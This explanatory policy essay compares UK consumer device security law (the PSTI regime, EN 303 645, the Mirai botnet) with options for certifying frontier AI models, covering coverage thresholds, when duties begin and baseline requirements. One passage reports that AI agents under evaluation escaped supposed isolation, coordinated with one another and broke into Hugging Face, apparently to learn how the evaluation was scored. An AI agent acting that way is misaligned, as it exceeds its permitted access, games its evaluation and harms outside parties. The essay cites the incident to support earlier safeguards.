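# Consumer device security rules as a precedent for certifying frontier AI

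## What the device rules are and why they are compared with AI certification

Consumer device security rules set minimum protections against hacking for household products that connect to the internet or to another device, such as cameras, televisions, smart speakers, toys and phones. The United Kingdom was the first country to write such rules into law. Part 1 of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act 2022 creates the duties, and Regulations from 2023 list the security requirements. Together they make up the PSTI regime, which took effect on 29 April 2024. A maker may not ship these "connectable products" with a shared or easily guessed default password. It must also publish how to report security flaws and the minimum period for which it will supply security updates.

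The three requirements come from a longer technical standard, EN 303 645, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security Road Map* lists Singapore, Finland and Germany among the countries whose national schemes build on the same standard or its predecessor. (IoT, the "internet of things", is the trade's name for everyday objects with a network connection.)

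The UK regime is compulsory, but it does not require certification, so nobody outside the company has to test a product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer assesses its own product and issues a statement of compliance, which must accompany the product to market. The statement need only record that the requirements are met "in the opinion of the manufacturer", according to the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which was then in charge of the policy. Anyone who cites the UK rules in support of certifying AI is therefore citing a precedent for a compulsory declaration that a regulator can check later, which is lighter and cheaper than certification.

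### Why the market left devices insecure

A shopper comparing two cameras can see the price and the picture quality, but not whether every unit left the factory with the password "admin". The government based its economic case for the law on that gap in DCMS's impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). Makers know more than buyers about the security of what they sell, so buyers cannot reward the careful ones. Surveys that DCMS collected suggest that many buyers do not know they have a problem. In one, about half of 6,482 participants left security out of their top four considerations when choosing a smart device, and 72% of that group said they expected security to be built in already. That expectation is understandable, because UK law already covered the electrical safety of the same products, and a shopper could easily suppose that it covered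 hacking too.

Manufacturers save money by neglecting security. Secure design, staff to handle reports of flaws, and years of updates all cost money, and the firm that reaches the shops first gains market share. The consumer group Which? examined 253 connectable products between October 2019 and January 2021. It found that 9.9% had default passwords and only four had clear information on how long updates would last.

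Informing buyers better would still not have solved the whole problem, because much of the harm falls on people who never bought the device. The standard example is Mirai, malware that spread through cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it worked. An infected device probed random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins over Telnet, an old unencrypted protocol. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, largely factory defaults. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device also began scanning while it waited for commands. Mirai's operators used this network of hijacked devices, called a botnet, for denial-of-service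 attacks, which flood a website or service with traffic to knock it offline.

Growth was fast. Mirai took nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at between 200,000 and 300,000, and peaked at about 600,000. In September 2016 it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with more than 600 gigabits of traffic per second. On 21 October it attacked Dyn, a company that translated web names into addresses for many large sites, and Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and others went down. (Official documents give device counts from 100,000 to 600,000, partly because some describe a single attack and others the whole botnet. Dyn gave the researchers about 107,500 addresses from its own attack.)

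The owners of the cameras hardly noticed. DCMS cites University of California researchers who estimated that the Dyn attack cost the owners about $115,000 in extra electricity and bandwidth. That is a little over a dollar per device if 100,000 devices took part, and less if there were more. Dyn lost about 8% of the web domains that had relied on it. An owner who loses a dollar and whose camera still works has no reason to complain to the maker or pay more for a safer model. Economists call a cost like Dyn's, which falls on neither the buyer nor the seller, an externality.

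Mirai is imperfect evidence for a national rule. A ban on default passwords directly addresses how Mirai infected devices. But Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of the infections, and a British sales rule affects devices there only if manufacturers change their designs for every market. That may happen, since Antonakakis and colleagues found that the design decisions and market shares of a handful of manufacturers largely determined which devices Mirai infected. A password ban also would not have addressed a variant that, by late November 2016, was spreading through a flaw in the protocol internet providers use to manage home routers. That variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom.

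### From voluntary code to law, 2018 to 2024

The government first tried persuasion. Its National Cyber Security Strategy of November 2016 set a goal for most online products to be "secure by default" by 2021. The government published a draft code of practice for manufacturers in March 2018 and the final version, with thirteen guidelines, on 14 October 2018. ETSI turned the code's ideas into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019, and expanded that into the European standard EN 303 645 in June 2020.

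Other governments adopted the guidelines more readily than manufacturers did. Australia and India published codes with the same thirteen principles, but by the time of the 2021 impact assessment, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the British code. By 2022, four years after that code appeared, only 27% of manufacturers had some way to receive reports of security flaws, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2023) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had by then taken over the policy. Under a voluntary code, a firm that complies bears a cost that its rivals can avoid, and some firms seem to have seen it that way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group whose members took part in the consultations, recalled in April 2024 that many manufacturers had told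 the government they would rather be regulated on security than compete on it.

Officials compared a voluntary label, a compulsory label and a compulsory baseline, meaning a short list of minimum requirements for every covered product. DCMS put the net benefit over ten years at £3.7 million for the voluntary label, about £1.06 billion for the compulsory label and £6.8 billion for the baseline. The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that the baseline would halve the number of cyber crime incidents. The ordering is easier to believe, because DCMS expected only firms that already met the requirements to adopt a voluntary label, whereas a baseline also binds firms that don't yet meet them.

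Parliament received the bill in November 2021 and the Act became law on 6 December 2022. Ministers made the Regulations in September 2023, and makers had until 29 April 2024 to comply. DSIT promised an interim review by 29 October 2026, before the first statutory report, due by April 2029. Officials were still collecting businesses' experience for that review in August 2026, when *UK DDCMS* (2026), from the industry association TechWorks, advertised a roundtable with the officials.

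### The basic concepts, followed through one camera

A company that wants to sell a home security camera in Britain needs to show that the camera meets the password rule and the other requirements. Any procedure for showing this is a conformity assessment, whoever carries it out. EN 303 645 has a published test method, ETSI TS 103 701. ETSI wrote it for laboratories and certifying bodies as well as for manufacturers that test their own products, so choosing the test doesn't determine who carries it out.

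Self-declaration means that the company's own engineers check the camera and the company signs for the result, which is all UK law requires. Certification means that an independent body examines the camera and attests in writing that it meets the requirements. Finland runs a national certification scheme for consumer devices. British manufacturers may also pay for outside testing, and some do. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) reports a survey of manufacturers that government contractors carried out shortly before the law took effect. Of the 31 firms that answered, 25 had prepared or planned a self-declaration, 16 had commissioned or planned third-party testing, and 13 had sought or would seek a formal third-party assessment. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the contractors had identified took part, and some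 declined for fear of exposing their own non-compliance.

A prior approval rule would keep the camera off sale until an authority had agreed. Such approval is separate from certification, though people often confuse the two. A company can obtain a certificate that no law requires, and an authority can grant approval after reading only the company's own paperwork. The PSTI regime has no approval step, so the camera may go on sale as soon as the maker has met the requirements and the statement of compliance accompanies it.

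If the camera already carries a security label from Singapore, British law treats the maker as having met the UK requirements without a second assessment, which is called deemed compliance. The arrangement dates from 1 January 2026 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore signs MoU with the United Kingdom on cooperation on mutual recognition*, 2025). The UK recognises a Japanese label, JC-STAR STAR-1, in the same way, and a maker can also rely on the matching provisions of EN 303 645 itself. Deemed compliance saves much repeated work, but the UK then depends on how carefully the other scheme was run.

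The last stage is market surveillance, a regulator's checks on products already on sale. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can ask for the maker's documents, buy a camera and test it, or follow up a researcher's complaint. It can also stop sales, recall products and impose fines. It does not inspect every product, and the UK Government's *Regulations*, the official guidance page for businesses, describes its approach as "risk-based". Because makers declare their own compliance, this is the first stage at which anyone else has to look for a false statement, apart from importers and retailers, who must confirm that the statement exists and may not sell a product they know to be non-compliant.

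According to DCMS, regulations under the Act may prescribe specific conformity assessment procedures for certain products, but the 2023 Regulations prescribe none. A future minister could therefore require laboratory tests for door locks, for example, without a new Act. Someone drafting an AI law might want the same option.

### Frontier models and the comparison

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though laws define the threshold differently. Developers train it on large amounts of text, computer code and images. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to a user's input. The same model can summarise a lease, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Most people use frontier models as a hosted service, typing into a website or an app such as ChatGPT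 while the model runs on the developer's computers. Other companies connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, so a customer talking to a bank's assistant may not know whose model it uses. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model, alter it or train away its safeguards, and the developer can no longer withdraw or update every copy.

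The market failure behind the device rules carries over fairly well to AI, and the comparison starts there. Customers cannot tell by using a model whether it would help a stranger plan an attack, or how it behaves in situations they never try. Safety testing takes time that a competitor may spend on getting to market. If a criminal uses a model to break into someone's network, the victim may never have used that model. But a model's user may intend the harm, whereas the owner of a Mirai camera was an unwitting bystander. The published update period for devices is meant to tell buyers more about the product, which does little to stop a buyer who intends harm.

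It is less clear whether the remedy also carries over, and which parts of the device structure would still work for a general-purpose product that few companies make and that changes after release.

A short baseline suits consumer devices because some faults, such as a default password, are faults in any device, whether it is a kettle or a camera. Faults of that sort are harder to identify in a general-purpose model. For example, the ability to find software vulnerabilities helps defenders patch them as much as it helps intruders exploit them.

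The number of products affects who should assess them. Contractors for DSIT mapped 1,024 connectable products from 394 manufacturers, and found too many offers on online marketplaces to map properly. Independent testing of every cheap gadget in such a market would be slow and costly, which is a good practical reason to let manufacturers declare their own compliance. Frontier AI does not have this problem, because a few developers make a few major releases a year. The difficulty there is that the companies being assessed hold much of the expertise, and control all of the access, needed to test their models.

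AI models can also change more than devices do after release. A camera maker signs a declaration for one design and ships many copies of it, and the camera remains recognisably the same product even after a security update. The developer of a hosted model can replace it overnight, or change the instructions, filters and tools around it, while keeping the same name. With an open-weight model, people the developer doesn't know make the changes. A declaration signed on the day of release could therefore describe a product that nobody is using a month later.

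## Deciding which products and companies are covered

Before anyone can sign a declaration, the law has to specify which products need one, which company must act, and what event starts the duty. A mistake here is hard to fix later, because even a very good test does nothing for a product the law doesn't cover. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

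### What counts as a connectable product

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* defines an "internet-connectable" product as one that can send and receive data over the internet using the Internet Protocol suite, the common set of rules for internet traffic. A "network-connectable" product cannot do this, but it can exchange data electrically or by radio and meets one of two conditions. Either it can connect directly to an internet-connectable product using a protocol from that suite, or it can use another method, such as Bluetooth, to connect directly to at least two products at once and to an internet-connectable product.

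The Smart Technology (Product Safety) Stakeholder Group's guide *PSTI* (2024) gives the example of a washing machine, which the rules cover if it has Wi-Fi but not if it can exchange data only with a single phone over Bluetooth. Coverage depends on what the device can do, so a Wi-Fi kettle counts even if its owner never connects it. A manufacturer can usually tell at the design stage whether a device is covered, but Mondaq's *The UK PSTI regime* reports that some companies could not tell whether a particular item was a "product" at all.

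The rules are for consumer goods, but *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, Section 54* also covers products sold to businesses if identical products are available to UK consumers. The Explanatory Notes to the *Product Security And Telecommunications Infrastructure* Act (2022) give the example of a smart camera that one distributor sells only to businesses while another advertises the same model to the public, and both distributors have duties. Second-hand goods are not covered, though unwanted returns and products that the manufacturer has reconditioned are. Ministers can extend the rules to second-hand goods if both Houses of Parliament approve.

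The rules mostly cover software because it serves a covered device. For example, a smart speaker's voice assistant may run on a large AI model in a data centre. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) require the speaker's maker to publish how to report security flaws in both the speaker and the assistant. The maker must also publish how long the assistant's software will receive updates, if it wrote or commissioned that software. This second duty probably doesn't apply to a model licensed ready-made from another company. Neither duty applies when the same assistant is opened in a web browser on a laptop.

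So the UK device law already applies to some AI models, but only when they come with a device, and it covers only their security flaws and updates. For software sold by itself, the government has relied on voluntary codes. That may change. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reported that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for breaches.

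A consumer test would work poorly for frontier AI because some of the models that most need checking may go only to selected business customers. For example, a developer might build a model to find software vulnerabilities and offer it only to a few security firms. A law modelled on Section 54 would not cover that model, because no identical version would be on sale to consumers.

### The exceptions and the reasons for them

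The government defined the covered products broadly, then exempted some of them. DSIT gives three reasons for exempting a product: robust legislation already covers it, better-suited legislation is coming, or the government needs to investigate before including it. Most of the entries below fall under one of these reasons, but the Northern Ireland entry is based on the UK's agreement with the EU.

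| Excepted product | Reason |
|---|---|
| Goods for supply in Northern Ireland under certain EU laws, such as lifts, fireworks and personal watercraft | The Windsor Framework keeps those EU laws in force there, and they bar extra national restrictions on goods that comply |
| Electric vehicle charge points | Regulations from 2021 already cover their cyber security |
| Medical devices | Medical device rules already apply; a phone that merely runs medical software stays in scope |
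| Smart meters and associated products | They must already have passed a National Cyber Security Centre assurance scheme |
| Desktops, laptops and tablets without a mobile connection | Complex supply chains and different threats; the government wanted to study them further. Computers made only for under-14s stay in scope |
| Cars, vans, buses and other motor vehicles | International vehicle rules on cyber security are more extensive and more appropriate |
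| Motorcycles, mopeds and quad bikes | Governments were extending the same vehicle rules to them |
| Tractors and forestry vehicles | The government wanted to consult the sector first |

The last three rows are recent. The government promised in 2021 to leave vehicles out, but the 2023 Regulations did not, so the password and update rules applied to cars and tractors in Great Britain from 29 April 2024. Northern Ireland already excepted them, the minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, 2025). The correction took effect on 25 February 2025, nearly four years after the promise and ten months after the rules did.

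The replacement rules for vehicles came later. New types of vehicle in Great Britain had to meet the international cyber security rules only from 1 June 2026, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). For about fifteen months before that, a new car model could go on sale without having to meet either set of rules. The practical gap was probably smaller, since the EU had required the same vehicle rules for new types from July 2022 and few manufacturers design a car for Britain alone. The gap for laptops has lasted longer. When DSIT exempted them in 2023, it acknowledged that no targeted UK security regulation applied to them.

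Drafters of an AI law will hear similar requests from hospitals, banks and carmakers, which have their own regulators. But one frontier model can serve all three at once, and none of those regulators is responsible for the model as a whole. The medical device exception offers a reasonable way to divide responsibility. Medical rules govern the diagnostic software, while the phone it runs on still has to meet the general baseline. An AI law could likewise leave each use to the sector's regulator and still cover the underlying model.

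### Manufacturers, importers and distributors

The manufacturer has most of the duties under the PSTI regime. It must meet the baseline, sign the statement of compliance, investigate reported failures, fix them and keep records for ten years. A company that sells someone else's product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If a supermarket puts its brand on a camera from a factory in Shenzhen, and the factory also markets the camera under its own name, both are manufacturers and each must comply, though they may prepare the statement jointly.

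An importer is anyone other than the manufacturer who brings a product into the UK from abroad. The importer must keep a copy of the statement for ten years or the whole support period, whichever is longer, and investigate any possible failure it is told about. It must contact the manufacturer about any failure by the manufacturer, notify the regulator and the distributors it supplied, and try to stop further sales if a fix looks unlikely.

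Distributors, mostly retailers, have lighter duties. They must check for the statement, refuse products they know or believe to be non-compliant, and report any failure to the regulator and others in the supply chain. They do not have to keep the statement or carry out their own investigations. Fieldfisher's *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime*, a law firm's briefing from April 2024, notes that none of the security requirements applied directly to retailers.

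This arrangement gives the hardest technical work to the company that can change the design, while firms inside the country check the paperwork and can halt sales. It would fit some AI supply chains. If a bank offers a chatbot under its own name, the own-brand rule would make the bank a manufacturer alongside the model's developer. The bank can't inspect the model's weights or repeat its safety tests, so making it responsible for the whole model would achieve little. It could reasonably confirm that the developer has published what the law requires, and take responsibility for the instructions and tools it added. A company that alters the model heavily may need to take on more responsibility.

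### Why existing stock was in doubt

Product law usually applies new requirements when a company "places" an item on the market, meaning when it first supplies that individual item there. Items already on the market can normally stay on sale under the old rules. The PSTI regime instead applies each time someone makes a product "available". *Meaning of other expressions used in Part 1*, section 56 of the Act, defines this as supplying the product, or offering to supply it, to a person in the UK.

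Under the usual approach, for example, a shop could have kept selling a camera that reached a British warehouse in 2023. The PSTI regime instead required the shop to have a statement of compliance for it from 29 April 2024, even if the camera's password was secure. CMS's *Connected products security rules to require compliance on sale*, another law firm's briefing, called this "highly unusual" and suggested that firms which could not obtain statements in time consider selling off or exporting their stock.

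Businesses also did not know what form the statement could take. The regulator confirmed only on 23 April 2024, six days before the deadline, that a digital statement could accompany a product, and it left each business to decide how. According to Fieldfisher, some retailers asked suppliers for legally binding assurances that their products complied. The firm doubted that a retailer that had itself committed an offence could recover its losses under such a contract. It expected many shops to keep products that might not comply on the shelves while they tried to complete the paperwork. Mondaq describes retailers and distributors still holding non-compliant stock after the rules began.

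The government chose a trigger that covered existing stock because a camera from a warehouse is as easy to hack as a new one. Exempting that stock would have left insecure devices on sale for months or years. The government could have covered existing stock and still avoided much of the confusion by settling the form of the statement earlier.

Legislators face the same choice for AI models already in use when a law takes effect. The EU AI Act follows the usual approach but adds a time limit, giving developers of general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A "made available" rule would cover an old hosted model at once, since the developer supplies it afresh every time a customer logs in. This would be less harsh than it was for retailers, because the developer controls the product and has no unsaleable stock. Open-weight models are closer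 to the retailers' case, because websites that offer the files for download did not make the models and may be unable to correct them.

### Computing power as a threshold

A manufacturer can tell whether device security rules cover a camera by checking whether it connects to a network. No equally simple feature separates a frontier model from an ordinary one, so legislators have looked for a numerical threshold.

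The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, its "training compute". The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and applies heavier duties, above 10²⁵ operations. California's line for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and includes later fine-tuning. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts with a common rule of thumb:

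C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The threshold's main attraction is that the developer has to plan and pay for the computing anyway, and nobody needs to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

Two open-weight models from 2024 show that training compute can be a misleading measure of capability. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but the model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama on most of the benchmarks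 it compared. The EU threshold therefore covers only the lower-scoring model, and California's covers neither. A model's training total also can't fall, so Llama 3.1 will remain above the EU threshold however outdated it becomes.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability using a fraction of the computing power. And a model may do better after release, without further training, if it spends longer on each question.

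The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, and letting a developer above the line argue that its model poses none. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes. Such powers are only useful if officials use them quickly. In Britain, adding cars to the list of excepted devices took nearly four years from promise to law, even though the change was uncontroversial. A delay that long would matter more for AI models, whose abilities change every few months.

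### Revenue as a threshold

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California uses the same revenue threshold to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, and the revenue threshold spares small firms a burden they may struggle to carry, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell. Such a company could train a very capable model and stay below the revenue threshold. A large retailer that trained one mediocre model just above the computing threshold would face the full set of duties because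 of its grocery sales. Covering the retailer is the less worrying mistake, because it can afford to comply.

How much harm such mistakes do depends on what the law requires. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company wrongly covered by such a law has to write documents. A prior approval rule would stop the same company from releasing its product without permission, so it would need a more accurate threshold.

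### Measuring ability directly

A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid both problems, if developers could agree on how to measure capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They proposed the limits to pace development, but a legislator could use similar ones to decide which models a law covers.

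Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and notes the probability, p, that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p )

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers can measure it without human graders, and it tends to fall as they make models larger and train them on more data.

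Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

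His first objection is serious for a legal threshold. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at breaking into computer systems, the model may improve greatly at that while predicting ordinary text no better than before, and a perplexity threshold would miss it. A company that had reached the limit would then have a reason to focus on this kind of training. The test can also wrongly cover a model that memorised the test passages during training, because it would score very well without being especially capable. And a developer could stay under the threshold by submitting a version adjusted to predict a little worse.

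Tests for particular dangerous abilities would come closer to measuring what lawmakers are worried about, but they are slower and experts dispute how to interpret them. For now, computing power seems the best first filter, provided that a regulator can also cover a capable model that falls below the threshold. Revenue is better suited to deciding how much a covered company must do than to deciding whether its model is dangerous.

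### When the duty should begin

Another advantage of computing power over perplexity or any other test of ability is that the developer knows how much will be used before the model exists. This matters because an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

Insecure devices do more harm as more of them are sold. A single prototype camera with a default password would have added almost nothing to a botnet the size of Mirai, so it made sense to tie the UK duties to supply.

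In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI models that can take actions on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

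This harm arose during testing, not from a sale or release. A duty that began at release would not have applied to a model still in testing, and it would do little to control how a developer experiments with a model already on sale. One incident can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that the testing a certification scheme would require can harm outsiders.

California's SB 53 partly adopts an earlier trigger. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. Large developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries to the state. But a company does not have to publish a report on a particular model until it deploys that model, and giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission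 within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but the notice does not make the next test any safer.

A better design would impose different duties at different stages. A developer could register when it begins a large training run, and show that its test environment is secure before it gives a model tools and a network connection. The full baseline and any public statement could wait until release. Earlier duties would burden work on many experimental models that never become products, and companies will resist opening confidential research to officials. These duties are also harder to enforce because an internal test, unlike a product launch, may be visible only to the company that runs it.

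### Who is the importer of an online model?

When a camera's manufacturer is abroad, the UK regulator can act against the importer, which handles the goods, holds the statement of compliance and can refuse to pass on a shipment. But a person in Leeds who uses a chatbot hosted overseas may deal directly with the foreign developer, without any British company being involved.

Sometimes a local firm stands between the developer and the user. A cloud company might offer the model from British data centres, or a software company might resell access to it. Either could check that the developer had supplied the required documents and stop offering the model if it learned of a serious failure. These duties would resemble an importer's and would fall on a company that already has a contract with the developer.

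The EU relies on a representative to cover direct access. The AI Act gives importers duties for high-risk AI systems, but a developer of general-purpose models based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for the authorities and answers their questions. It must give up the role if the developer breaks the rules. This gives the authorities a contact inside the EU, but the representative has no shipment it can hold back, and users can still reach the model through the developer's website if the representative resigns.

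The PSTI duties apply when a manufacturer intends its product for the UK market, or ought to know that it will end up there. The same test would work fairly well for a foreign developer that accepts British customers and payments. It would be harder to apply to a developer that publishes its weights worldwide and has no customers in Britain. A download site could take on a distributor's duties and remove the files, but it could not remove copies already on people's computers, just as a shop cannot retrieve cameras it has already sold.

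## Writing the baseline requirements

The UK government took most of its security requirements for consumer devices from the ETSI standard EN 303 645, and made a small part of that standard compulsory. AI security standards have started to develop in the same way.

### How the device standard works

UK law still cites the 2020 edition of ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, which groups its provisions under thirteen headings and adds a chapter on personal data. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. Pandza and Meister (2020), in their slides on the standard, give totals of 33 requirements and 35 recommendations.

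| Group | Requirements | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 5 | 0 | Each device has its own password, or the user chooses one |
| Reports of vulnerabilities | 1 | 2 | The manufacturer publishes a disclosure policy |
| Software updates | 7 | 9 | Updates are simple to apply |
| Stored secrets | 4 | 0 | No passwords or secret keys in the source code |
| Secure communication | 4 | 4 | Changing security settings over a network requires a login |
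| Exposed attack surfaces | 3 | 6 | Unused network connections are off |
| Software integrity | 0 | 2 | The device checks its own software when it starts |
| Security of personal data | 2 | 1 | The manufacturer lists every camera, microphone and other sensor |
| Resilience to outages | 0 | 3 | The device keeps working locally without the internet |
| Usage data | 0 | 1 | The manufacturer looks for oddities such as a surge in failed logins |
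| Deletion of user data | 1 | 3 | Users can easily erase their data from the device |
| Installation and maintenance | 0 | 3 | The manufacturer explains how to set the device up securely |
| Input checks | 1 | 0 | Software checks the data it receives |
| Data protection chapter | 4 | 1 | Users can withdraw consent at any time |
| Written reasons | 1 | 0 | The manufacturer explains each recommendation it does not follow |

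Four of the thirteen groups contain only recommendations, and many of the requirements are conditional. The password rules, for example, apply only to devices that use passwords, and a small battery-powered window sensor may be too limited to run some of the protections.

ETSI designed the baseline to stop simple attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as guessable passwords. The baseline does not focus on sophisticated or prolonged attacks, or on attacks that require sustained physical access to the device.

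Most provisions set a result and leave the method to the manufacturer. For example, a device must make repeated password guessing over a network impracticable. One company might lock the account after a few failures and another might lengthen the wait between attempts. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2025) also accepts two-factor login. The same provision can therefore cover a light bulb and a television, and ETSI does not have to rewrite it whenever engineers find a better technique.

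Manufacturers must also record a reason for each recommendation they do not follow. The standard includes a form for this, which they can publish or keep until an assessor asks for it. The 2024 edition of ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* gives the example of a device that processes payments. The standard recommends letting users delete all their personal data from the related online service, but the manufacturer may need some of those records to detect fraud. The rule makes manufacturers consider every recommendation, but nobody has to accept their reasons before the product goes on sale.

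The 2024 edition has 42 recommendations and about 36 requirements. In 2020 ETSI expected later editions to make some recommendations compulsory as products improved. The 2024 edition repeats that expectation, but all 35 original recommendations are still recommendations. Some were reworded or split in two. The extra requirements come mostly from splitting old ones and from a new limit on how much personal data a device may collect and keep.

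ETSI tightened some wording. The 2020 edition excused any "constrained" device from the rule requiring protection against password guessing, while the 2024 edition excuses a device only if its use limits its resources so much that it cannot have that protection. But in those four years ETSI's members did not turn any recommendation ("should") into a requirement ("shall"), even for products as familiar as cameras and door locks. Anyone planning to start with a low AI baseline and raise it later should expect raising it to be slow.

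### What makes a requirement checkable

The rule on vulnerability reports is among the easiest to check. The manufacturer must publish a contact address and state when it will acknowledge a report and when the reporter will receive updates. Anyone can check online whether it has published this information, but finding out whether it keeps to its timetable requires submitting a real report.

Passwords are harder to check than they seem, because one can look random and still be easy to guess. Suppose a company creates each camera's password by putting its serial number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking string. If the company keeps eight bytes of the result, the password has 16 characters and about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for anyone to try. But if the company made a million cameras with consecutive serial numbers, an attacker who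 knows the formula needs to try at most a million passwords.

ETSI describes a fix in which the factory stores a secret value in protected hardware and combines it with the serial number before applying the formula. The resulting password looks no different from the weak one, so a tester who examines only the camera could easily miss the weakness. The tester also needs the manufacturer's description of how it generates passwords.

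Another provision requires manufacturers to disable unused network connections. A tester can scan the device for open connections and compare them with the manufacturer's list of those the device needs. The scan is objective, but the list depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement.

"Security updates shall be timely" is much vaguer. ETSI mentions 90 days as the usual time for fixing a software flaw, but it sets no limit, because a hardware fault or a flaw in another company's component can take longer. If a new product has not had any updates yet, an assessor can only review the company's plans.

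ETSI also requires "best practice cryptography", which it defines partly by whether anyone has a feasible attack using techniques that are readily available now. This keeps the requirement current without a new edition, but an unchanged device can stop meeting the standard because attackers have improved.

Broadly worded requirements leave work for whoever runs the assessments. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had to write its own additions to ETSI's test method because the standard and the method were too generic. ETSI warns that some ways of meeting its requirements can be difficult or impossible to demonstrate in certain test regimes. It expects narrower standards to supply fully testable requirements for particular products, and has worked on such standards for door locks and voice-controlled devices.

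The EU needed more precise wording for its product laws. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security* describes EN 303 645 as unsuitable for direct use as a harmonised standard under the EU's radio equipment rules or its Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law on the security of digital products. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and formally recognised, so a product that meets it is presumed to meet the law.

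European standards bodies wrote a separate series for radio equipment, EN 18031. The Commission recognised it in January 2025, but a product gets no presumption of conformity if its users can choose not to set a password. The standards bodies and the Commission disagreed about what the password rule should allow, even though default passwords are probably the best-known fault in the field.

### The three duties in UK law

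The UK requires far less than the ETSI standard does. The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* impose three duties, which correspond to four of the standard's 68 provisions.

Under the password duty, a manufacturer must give each unit its own password or let the user choose one. A preset password must not follow a counter, as "password1" and "password2" do, or be based on public information. It may be based on a serial number only if the manufacturer uses encryption or a secret key in a way that counts as good practice. The Regulations also ban any other password that a skilled and experienced cryptographer would consider too easy to guess. These rules don't apply while the device is in its factory state, so a camera may arrive with a shared password if the owner has to replace it during set-up.

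The reporting duty closely follows ETSI's. The company must provide its contact details and reply times in English, free of charge, without requiring anyone to request them or give personal details. The company chooses how fast to reply, and the duty does not require it to fix the reported flaw.

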